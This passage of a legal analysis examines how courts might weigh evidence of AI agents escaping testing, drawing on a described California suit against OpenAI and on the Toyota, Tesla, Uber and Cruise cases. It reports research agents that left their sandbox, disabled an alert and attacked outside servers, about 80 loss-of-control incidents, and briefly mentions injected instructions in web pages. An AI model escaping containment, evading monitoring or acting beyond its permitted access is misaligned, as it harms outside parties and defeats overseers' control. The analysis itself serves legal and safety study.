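The changes OpenAI made after 20 July are harder to use as evidence. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause a flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The June alert was real, so under this policy the team would have paused the run. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. A claimant could not use the new monitoring to prove that OpenAI had been negligent without it. But if OpenAI argued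 that no practical monitoring could have caught the agents, the claimant could use the statement to prove otherwise. OpenAI's lawyers would be wise to concede that the monitoring was feasible and argue only that it had not seemed necessary.

A judge may therefore have to divide the technical report. Many federal courts treat an investigation of what went wrong as separate from the repairs that follow, so the judge would admit the history of the incident but might exclude much of the plan of action. The sentence about hindsight is part of the history. It is an admission that there were signals and that an earlier response was possible, but not that a careful company would have responded.

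In a product liability case, the choice of court could matter greatly. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed a driver injured in an off-road vehicle to show that the maker had later switched its gearboxes from aluminium to a stronger metal. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a defect in place merely to avoid creating evidence. A victim suing OpenAI for product liability in a state court could try to use the new monitoring directly as evidence, though an experimental model that OpenAI never sold may not count as a product.

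The rule against using repairs also doesn't stop a judge from considering them when deciding on an injunction. OpenAI will want the judge to hear about them. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). If OpenAI raises this, California could question whether the monitoring works.

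### "Over 80 times"

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". This is the most damaging statement attributed to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not publish it. An allegation in a complaint is not evidence, so the state would have to produce what OpenAI actually wrote or said. If OpenAI described 80 "security events" and the state's lawyers supplied the words "lost control", the admission is much weaker.

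News reports have already changed the meaning of escaping control. Katz (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* that the agents "escaped containment" more than 80 times, and Mills describes the incidents as involving access to outside networks and websites. An agent that disabled an alert without leaving OpenAI's systems would be out of control in one sense, but would not fit either description.

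The total also depends on the unit. The July episode alone could produce very different numbers.

| What counts as one loss of control | July total |
|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 |
| Each outside organisation or customer whose system or account the agents used, as OpenAI describes them | At least 3 |
| Each Hugging Face worker on which agents ran code | 41 |
| Each agent that took part in the attack | About 700 |

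If the 80 include the Hugging Face attack, they cannot be a count of agents. They are more likely to be separate episodes, which would make the figure more serious than it first appears, because one episode can involve hundreds of agents. But some might be trivial, such as an agent opening a single forbidden web page.

A low incident rate is not much of a defence on foreseeability when a company runs many agents. OpenAI might argue that 80 incidents are a tiny share of its tests, because it has reviewed millions of runs since July. If it reviewed two million, the rate would be one in 25,000. At that rate, a company that starts 25,000 agents in one test should expect about one incident each time, and OpenAI started tens of thousands in July.

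The dates of the incidents matter more than either number. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about before the attack could have served as warnings. Those it learned about afterwards, whenever they happened, are useful mainly for the nuisance claim. A judge could order OpenAI to list each incident with its date, the limit the agent crossed, the systems it reached and the day an employee first learned of it. The state says that OpenAI has refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents", which would weaken any complaint by OpenAI that the total is vague.

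### Warnings to investors

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing contain similar material. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company also anticipates that customers and users might sue over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund reports that the amended filing suggests the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

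A court would admit these statements against Anthropic, but they prove less than the plaintiffs suggest. Securities law requires a company to disclose its material risks, and shareholders can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers list nearly everything. A warning that AI in general could act without human intervention doesn't show that Anthropic knew its own test was connected to the internet. The filing also came after the incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, so it isn't an earlier warning of them. It would be better evidence about an escape in 2027, because Anthropic would have trouble claiming that it had never considered the possibility.

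Engineers' records are usually better evidence of notice than executives' predictions, because the records concern a particular system and week. For a jury, the 27 June alert would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's negligence than anything Altman wrote about the end of the world.

### Whether candour would suffer

Companies may stop writing candid reports if claimants can quote them in court. OpenAI did not have to publish 38 pages on its failures, and other developers will notice that those pages contain some of California's best evidence.

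*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, by Axios, notes that OpenAI published the report in the same week that Alabama sent it a subpoena, so the prospect of litigation evidently didn't stop the company from publishing. But the report may not contain everything that OpenAI learned. OpenAI says that it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, and a company can try to keep such work confidential. Litigation may be less likely to stop companies from publishing reports than to make them put their frankest analysis in documents that they can withhold. Courts don't always accept claims of confidentiality. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

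Excluding candid reports altogether would do more harm than good. A developer could then keep an embarrassing fact out of court by publishing it, and victims often have no other source. Companies also have reasons besides generosity to disclose, including reporting laws, investors and the risk that a victim will disclose the incident first, as Hugging Face did.

Aviation law offers a compromise. In the United States, federal law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the probable cause of air crashes from civil suits for damages, but claimants can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI incidents would probably need a public investigator, because a company writing its own report could label any awkward fact as analysis. Under that rule, a victim suing OpenAI for damages could show the jury the June alert and the advice to let the run continue, but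 not the investigator's opinion that the advice had led to the attack.

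## Proving a software fault nobody can reproduce: the Toyota cases

Long before OpenAI did, Toyota faced the claim that a machine had acted on its own. In 2009 and 2010 it recalled millions of cars after drivers reported sudden acceleration. Toyota blamed floor mats that trapped the accelerator, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Many of the injured blamed the software that controlled the engine. They had no recording of the software failing, and nobody could reproduce the failure, so US courts had to decide how much a claimant must prove about such a fault.

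### What NASA tested

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator and the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine. The new cars had sensors on the pedal, a motor on the throttle and software connecting the two. In 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether this system could open the throttle by itself.

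NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focuses on the 2005 Camry. Engineers used automated tools to search more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to unintended acceleration. They also took six Camrys whose owners had complained and exposed them to radio waves at three to eight times the usual certification strength. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. In a separate test, the throttle opened when engineers fed a strong signal directly into two of the pedal's wires, a signal that would not occur there on the road.

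NASA identified two ways in which the throttle might open wide without the car storing a fault code. One required two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In a pedal from one complaint car, engineers found that a "tin whisker", a hair-thin crystal of metal, had caused a fault that could have been the first of these. But if such faults were common, Toyota's warranty records should have contained many fault codes, and they did not. The other way was a malfunction in the main processor that the backup processor did not detect. The engineers found nothing in the code that would cause such a malfunction.

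NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the worst incidents, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Some public statements were much blunter. Lexus Enthusiast (2011) carried one that read, "There is no electronic cause behind dangerous unintended acceleration incidents in Toyotas."

NASA had good reason to be more careful. Owners reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Six cars driven day and night at 60 miles an hour would take about 440 years to cover that distance. Searching the code and stressing the electronics can find faults sooner, but only those that the tools can detect or the engineers think to provoke. The Camry also could not save the state of its software before an incident, so a mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find nothing wrong whether or not the software had failed.

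NASA also relied on what Toyota told it. Its report lists error-correcting memory among the system's protections. Michael Barr, a software engineer testifying against Toyota, later told a jury that the 2005 Camry had no such hardware and that Toyota had told NASA by email that it did. This account of his testimony comes from Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that has long criticised Toyota. If Barr was right, NASA discounted one kind of fault because of a part that the car didn't have. Outside investigators of an AI incident run the same risk when they rely on the developer's description of its own safeguards.

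### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, it would not slow down. The car ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Bookout took five months to recover, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. When the case came to trial in October 2013, Toyota had won both injury cases that had reached a jury since the recalls, according to Claims Journal (2013). It won another in California that month. But *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) points out that none of those juries had heard evidence of software defects.

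Barr led a team of seven engineers who had been reading Toyota's code since January 2012 in a secure room in Maryland. Guards let nobody carry paper in or out, or wear a belt or watch. The work took more than 20 months, and Barr's report ran to over 800 pages. The team examined parts that NASA had not had time for, including the backup processor's code, which Barr says Toyota itself had never reviewed. Lawyers for many claimants had hired Barr, so they could share the cost. A single company whose servers an AI agent had damaged would find it much harder to pay for such work.

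The Camry's main processor divided its work among 24 tasks, all of which had to keep running. One task decided how far to open the throttle and also ran many of the fail-safes. Toyota wanted the task's name kept secret, so the lawyers called it Task X. Barr testified that corrupted memory could stop Task X, leaving the throttle stuck and disabling the fail-safes that should have closed it. The program that should have detected a stopped task was not designed to do so. In test cars, Barr's team demonstrated a link between these defects and a loss of throttle control, but this did not show that Bookout's Camry had failed in the same way.

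Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised how Toyota wrote its software. He cited a rule of thumb that code has about one major bug for every 30 breaches of the industry's coding rules. Barr had counted 81,514 breaches, which would imply about 2,700 major bugs. A jury could reasonably take that number as a sign of careless programming, but it doesn't show which bug, if any, caused a crash in Oklahoma.

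Barr concluded that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash. Nothing stored in the car could confirm this, so the supporting evidence had to come from the driver's testimony and marks on the road. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* stresses the advantage that Bookout had survived and could testify. She had applied the parking brake, and the rear tyres had left skid marks 150 feet long on one side and 25 feet on the other. Graham Esdale, one of her lawyers, said that Toyota "just couldn't explain those away".

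Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The skid marks from her parking brake don't fully rule this out. They prove that she was trying to stop, but a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal is also trying to stop, and the marks don't show where her foot was. They do show that she had time to realise something was wrong and try the parking brake, which makes it somewhat less likely that she pressed the wrong pedal without noticing.

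On 24 October the jury awarded $1.5 million for each woman and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed jurors to consider punitive damages. Toyota then asked for a settlement, according to Beasley Allen, Esdale's law firm, and the two sides agreed on a confidential sum before the jury could decide on those damages. As a result, no appeals court reviewed Barr's evidence. The verdict is a useful example of what can persuade a jury, but it doesn't bind any other court.

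### The malfunction doctrine

Bookout's lawyers could name the fault they blamed. A claimant who can't may still rely on the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from how a product failed. The standard version is section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 3, a jury may infer that the product had a defect when the maker sold it, and that the defect caused the harm, if the incident:

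- was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect; and
- was not, in this particular case, solely the result of something else.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a car has done only 300 miles when the driver feels something crack below the steering column, the wheel spins to the right and the car hits a wall. An engineer lists four defects that could have caused this but can't say which one did. The driver doesn't have to prove which one it was, because a new car's steering should not fail in normal driving and each of the four would be the maker's responsibility.

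The inference is weaker for an older product, because wear, bad repairs or misuse might explain the failure. In a Georgia case about a truck whose brakes failed, the cause could have been a defect, a careless repair or the heavy trailer the truck was towing, and the claimant lost. Another Georgia claimant, whose airbags had not inflated, also lost. The car had done 50,000 miles in three years, and the claimant had no expert who could rule out other causes.

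### The St. John ruling

In April 2009, Ida St. John, 83, stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds, hit a tree and ended up against the gymnasium. She died three years later, and her estate continued the case in a federal court in California that was handling many of the Toyota suits. Judge Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, had to decide whether the estate had enough evidence for a trial.

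Selna excluded much of the best evidence against Toyota. One expert had found a bug that might open the throttle fully from idle, but admitted that nobody had tested the theory, although it could be tested. Selna therefore would not let the jury hear about the bug. The Task X theory did not fit St. John's case. When Task X dies, the throttle freezes at its current angle, which could explain why a moving car like Bookout's would not slow down. But St. John's car had been standing still with the throttle nearly closed, and freezing it there would have left the engine idling.

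Barr and the other experts could still describe how software tasks might stop running and what unpredictable effects this could have, but they could not testify that software had caused the crash. Barr also could not tell the jury that St. John had pressed the correct pedal, because he had no personal knowledge of it. In Oklahoma, however, he testified that there had been no pedal mistake, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013).

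Even so, Selna let the estate go to trial on its claims that the Camry's design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers. His main reason was that the software kept no record of its failures. If it had, the absence of any recorded failure would have supported Toyota, but without such records the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive". Selna also would not fault the experts for "failing to test the untestable". One expert had calculated that the software's 24 tasks could die in more than 16 million combinations (2²⁴, since each could be running or dead), and the result could also depend on what the car was doing at the time.

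Selna also relied on an earlier Georgia case in which a tyre had burst and destroyed the supposedly defective part. The court in that case had ruled that a maker could not escape liability on the grounds that the defect had destroyed the evidence. Selna acknowledged that no Georgia court had clearly extended this reasoning from manufacturing mistakes to flawed designs, so he was predicting what the state's highest court would do.

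Toyota objected that the estate had to rule out a pedal mistake first. Selna answered that the jury would settle that question. If the jurors believed that St. John had not touched the accelerator, the car must have malfunctioned, because nothing else would explain its behaviour. So a jury may infer an unidentified defect when the product could not have recorded one, experts can explain how such a defect might arise, and the jury can reject the main innocent explanation. The ruling decided only that a reasonable jury could find the Camry defective.

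### The risk of blaming the machine

Selna's approach makes the case depend heavily on the driver's memory, but people who press the wrong pedal usually believe they are braking. NASA found that pedal mistakes cause some of these incidents, though nobody could reliably estimate how many. It also found that complaints rose after publicity about Toyota's recalls but did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. News coverage may therefore have led some drivers to blame the car.

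An invented example shows how drivers' testimony and skid marks could mislead a jury. Suppose that of 1,000 sudden-acceleration crashes, drivers pressed the wrong pedal in 950 and software failed in 50. If every driver honestly testifies to braking, a jury that believes them all will be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Now suppose that long skid marks appear in half of the software crashes and only 5 per cent of the others. Skid marks would then appear in 25 software crashes and about 47 pedal mistakes, so software would have caused only about one in three of the crashes with skid marks. The true proportions are unknown, but a claimant who relies on this kind of evidence should have to show that the innocent explanation is unlikely, not merely that a software fault was possible.

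Other judges have been stricter than Selna. In 2012 a federal court in Georgia heard a case about a Ford that had caught fire while parked in a garage. The owners' expert would not say that a defective switch had probably caused the fire, and the judge saw no reason to let jurors with no technical knowledge draw a conclusion that the expert would not. Selna thought the decision misread Georgia law, but it is still a sensible warning for AI cases, because jurors know even less about why a language model acts as it does than about why a switch might catch fire.

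### Applying the doctrine to an AI agent

An AI transcript contains far more than the 2005 Camry's recorder, which stored no data from before a crash. On Selna's reasoning, this could help a developer that has kept complete transcripts and other logs, because if a competent expert finds no sign of a fault in them, that is some evidence that there was none. If the developer kept no transcripts, the lack of a recorded fault proves nothing, and the claimant has a better argument for inferring that there was one. But even a full transcript may not reveal a defect in the model itself, since training can make a model reckless without leaving a broken part or an error code.

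A judge might apply Selna's treatment of the untested bug to AI, and exclude a theory about a model's conduct if the claimant's expert could have tested it by re-running the model but didn't. As long as OpenAI withholds access to its research model, someone suing over the Hugging Face attack could fairly argue that OpenAI has made their theory impossible to test.

The doctrine's first condition is harder to meet for an AI agent than for a car. Everyone knows that a car should not accelerate unless someone presses the pedal, but some unpredictability is normal in a language model, and users often want answers they did not expect. If someone asks an agent to plan a holiday in Spain and it suggests Portugal, that is hardly a defect. If it logs in to an airline's staff system with a stolen password to find a cheaper seat, a jury could more easily infer that something was wrong with it. The claimant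 should therefore have to show that the agent did something a properly designed agent would not do, and may need an expert to explain how a properly designed agent behaves.

A developer might respond that every advanced model occasionally does such things. That could weaken an inference that this particular model was faulty, but it wouldn't defeat a claim that the whole design is unsafe. Under Georgia law, the jury in the St. John case would have weighed the Camry's risks against its usefulness and asked whether a safer design was practical. Selna let experts describe a system that would let the brake override the throttle. NASA had noted that such a system protects drivers whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or in the software. In response to the 2011 findings, NHTSA considered requiring both brake overrides and event recorders, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

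The nearest equivalent for an agent is a control outside the model that cuts the agent's network connection as soon as the agent contacts a forbidden system. A claimant who shows that this control was practical and would have stopped the attack doesn't need to explain what went wrong inside the model. Proving this will often be easier than asking a jury to infer a hidden defect.

### Who counts as the driver

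In the Toyota cases, the main alternative explanation to a defect was driver error. An AI agent's user can also make a mistake. Suppose a shop's manager tells an agent to "clear out the old accounts", and it deletes the account of every customer who has bought nothing for a month. The manager may have given a careless instruction, or the agent may have misinterpreted a reasonable one. But the transcript preserves the manager's exact words, so a jury would not have to rely on memory, as it did for the position of St. John's foot.

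An outsider can also interfere, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. The developer could then argue that the attacker caused the harm, not a defect. The claimant would reply that such attacks are well known and a safe agent should resist them. The malfunction doctrine can't settle that argument, because it only helps a jury decide whether there was a defect, and here the parties disagree about what counts as one.

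In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had no equivalent of a driver to blame, because it trained the research model, wrote its instructions, built the sandbox and started the agents itself. But section 3 covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so a victim of the unreleased research model would probably have to prove negligence instead.

Responsibility was more divided in Anthropic's incidents, where another company, Irregular, had built the test. Someone whose systems Claude damaged could argue that either the model or the test environment must have been faulty. In the Restatement's steering example, one manufacturer was responsible for all four possible defects, but here a different company would be responsible for each of the two possible faults. The failure alone would not show which company should pay.

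California's Civil Code section 1714.46 limits a developer's ability to argue that the model acted on its own, like a driver who chose to press the pedal. That defence makes little sense in product liability anyway, because the model is part of what the developer supplied. Blaming it would be like Toyota blaming the throttle. The comparison with a driver is harder to apply when a person and the software share control, as in a Tesla with driver assistance switched on.

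## Who was driving: crash data in the Tesla, Uber and Cruise cases

When a person and a car's software share control, a court has to work out what each was doing in the seconds before a crash. Cars now record much of this, so lawyers argue less about what the car did and more about whether the person could have stopped it. They also argue about whether the manufacturer has handed over all its data.

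### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the car ahead and steered it within its lane. It was a "Level 2" system on the car industry's scale of automation, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

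Neither McGee nor the software had full control. Autopilot's cruise control limited the speed to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, while the car kept steering itself. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal by 20 per cent, and that McGee pressed it no further than that. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency brake.

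The table lists the main events in order. Some of the distances come from an annotated video that the jury watched, as Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The radar figure is the victims' claim, which appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Where the record gives only a time or only a distance, the other is calculated assuming a steady 62 mph.

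| Time before impact | Distance from the Tahoe | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | Not recorded | The screen warns McGee that the cruise control will not brake |
| 11 seconds or more | At least 1,000 feet | A driver watching the road could see the junction |
| 3.8 seconds | 350 feet | The radar detects the Tahoe, according to the victims |
| 1.9 seconds | 170 feet | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
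| 1.65 seconds | 150 feet | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and gives no reason |
| 1.3 seconds | 116 feet | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

A car braking hard from 62 mph on a dry road needs roughly 170 feet to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. If the Tesla first detected the Tahoe at 170 feet, a warning would have come too late for McGee to stop. If it detected the Tahoe at 350 feet, a driver who took a second and a half to react would still have had more than 200 feet to brake.

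Judging only by those last seconds, McGee was mostly to blame. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and both sides accepted that in the final five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But the car had also recorded his driving over the previous three months, including 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks the driver out for repeatedly ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had these records but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

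On the first of the five facts, Tesla's manual set a limit that the software didn't enforce. The manual said that Autosteer, the steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on a two-lane country road that ended at a junction.

### The missing snapshot

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video and other sensor data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. It then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025), which worked from the trial transcript. The deletion was automatic, and the deleted data could still be recovered.

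The victims' lawyers began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024, it repeated in court that it had nothing more to produce.

Much earlier, about two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator had taken the car's two computers to a Tesla service centre to recover their data. A technician copied some data but told him it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on was risky because it can start software updates that overwrite deleted files.

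In August 2024 the victims' lawyers got both computers back from the police. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The lawyers' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that he would do the same if he wanted to destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy, which duplicates the memory without changing it. Within minutes he found the snapshot data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file just after the crash. He did not testify at the trial, but Alan Moore, the victims' forensic engineer, did.

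The victims asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that the car was defective. She refused both requests in April 2025. Penalties that severe require proof of bad faith, and she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The victims also had the file three months before the trial. She found that Tesla had been negligent in handling the data and ordered it to pay the victims' costs for the search, including lawyers' and experts' fees.

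Electrek describes the same events as years of deliberate deception, which goes well beyond what Bloom found. Some evidence supported Electrek's view. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said it had no reason to hide a file proving that McGee had time to react. But the file also showed that the car had detected a pedestrian and given no warning. Because the file helped both sides, its contents are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

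### The verdict and the appeal

Bloom let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main criticisms of the design: Tesla did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and it did too little to keep drivers attentive. Mary Cummings, one of the victims' experts, conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have picked up his phone without Autopilot. An expert can re-run an AI model to test how it would have behaved under different conditions, but cannot do the same with a driver.

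In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), it awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

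Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. The second argument may be true of automatic braking at 62 mph. It is less convincing about the other two criticisms, because General Motors had been selling a driver-assistance system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

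Tesla had a better objection to the evidence about the missing snapshot, because what a company does with a file after a crash cannot make the car's design defective. Bloom ruled during the trial that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the victims' lawyers tell the jury that it showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. The evidence probably influenced the jury. Cummings told the press that she thought the punitive damages were for covering up data, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect.

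Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. If that court accepted both of Tesla's fallback arguments on damages, Tesla would owe about $46 million instead of $243 million.

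The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed one, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. OpenAI's lawyers may want to quote that brief, because Florida is suing OpenAI and Alabama is investigating it.

### Uber's operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the street. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road, whereas McGee was a customer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and a camera that faced Vasquez.

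The software had been driving for 19 minutes. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

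The software registered an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. An audible warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the self-driving system off.

A record of who had control at the moment of impact would therefore have named Vasquez as the driver. It would also have named McGee, because his Autopilot had switched itself off before the crash. Both records would have been accurate but very misleading, because only data from the preceding minutes shows who had really been driving.

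The camera showed Vasquez looking down repeatedly during the trip, including for most of the last six seconds. Police obtained records showing her phone had been streaming a television talent show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

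The logs alone could not have proved what a person in Vasquez's seat could have seen. They show when the car's sensors detected Herzberg, but radar and lasers can detect someone in the dark before a driver could see them. A prosecutor who reviewed the case asked for an expert to work this out, and warned that the video probably didn't show the driver's view accurately.

The investigators also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could watch the cabin videos afterwards but rarely did. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It named Uber's poor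 safety management as a contributing factor, including the company's failure to guard against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

Only Vasquez faced charges. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain the decision in detail, but part of the reason is probably that the evidence against Vasquez was much simpler. A camera had recorded her failure second by second. Uber's failures were decisions made by different engineers and managers over many months, and a prosecutor would have had to show that they amounted to a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

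The result was legally defensible, but it poorly reflected who could have prevented the death. Vasquez could have prevented it by watching the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had removed the colleague who might have noticed. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to prevent the crash.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had no operator to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled out of traffic as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

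Cruise met several regulators the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff at the meetings played the video, or tried to over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, also left it out, as did an update ten days after the crash.

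California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, about $2.1 million in total. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgement and hostility to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. To settle the criminal case, however, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission deserves more weight than the conclusions of a law firm hired by Cruise.

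The meetings also show that a company can hand over a complete record and still leave the other side uninformed. The crucial seconds were in the video, but nobody pointed them out. Similarly, a developer could give a regulator 1,300 transcripts without telling it what they contain. A court should also ask for a written account of the important events, because a company can be punished if that account is false.

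### Recorders that log each handover

Some rules now require automated cars to record who is in control. The United Nations' Regulation No. 157 does this for systems that drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else. Many countries apply it, though the United States does not. Germany added its own requirement in 2017, in section 63a of its Road Traffic Act. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but this rule does not require cars to record who is in control.

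| Rule | What the record contains | How long it lasts | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Each time the system switches on or off and how; requests for the driver to take over and why; driver overrides; emergency manoeuvres; serious faults; detected collisions. Each entry has the date, the time to within a second and the software version | New entries replace the oldest. The benchmark is 2,500 entries, or about six months of use | National law decides, but the data must be readable through a standard socket in the car |
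| Germany, section 63a | Time and position at each change of control, each request to take over and each technical fault | Six months, or three years after an accident | Traffic authorities; people with a legal claim over an accident; researchers, in anonymous form |
| NHTSA's reporting order | Crashes in which automation was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, with the place, speed, injuries and a description | The order sets no period for the car's own recordings | NHTSA, which publishes most fields but lets companies keep some confidential |

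The 30-second window in NHTSA's order covers systems that switch off just before impact. Both the Tesla and Uber crashes would have qualified had the order existed. Companies may keep some fields confidential, including the description of the crash and whether the system was operating where its maker intended, two of the things a victim would most want to know. NHTSA first required reports of serious crashes within a day, then extended the deadline to five days in 2025.

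Most American cars also have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar data. Federal rules have long required only about five seconds of data from before a crash, and NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 to extend this to 20 seconds. A 20-second recording would have covered the moments just before McGee's crash but none of his strikeouts. Under federal law the data belong to the car's owner, so other people generally need the owner's consent or a court order to access them.

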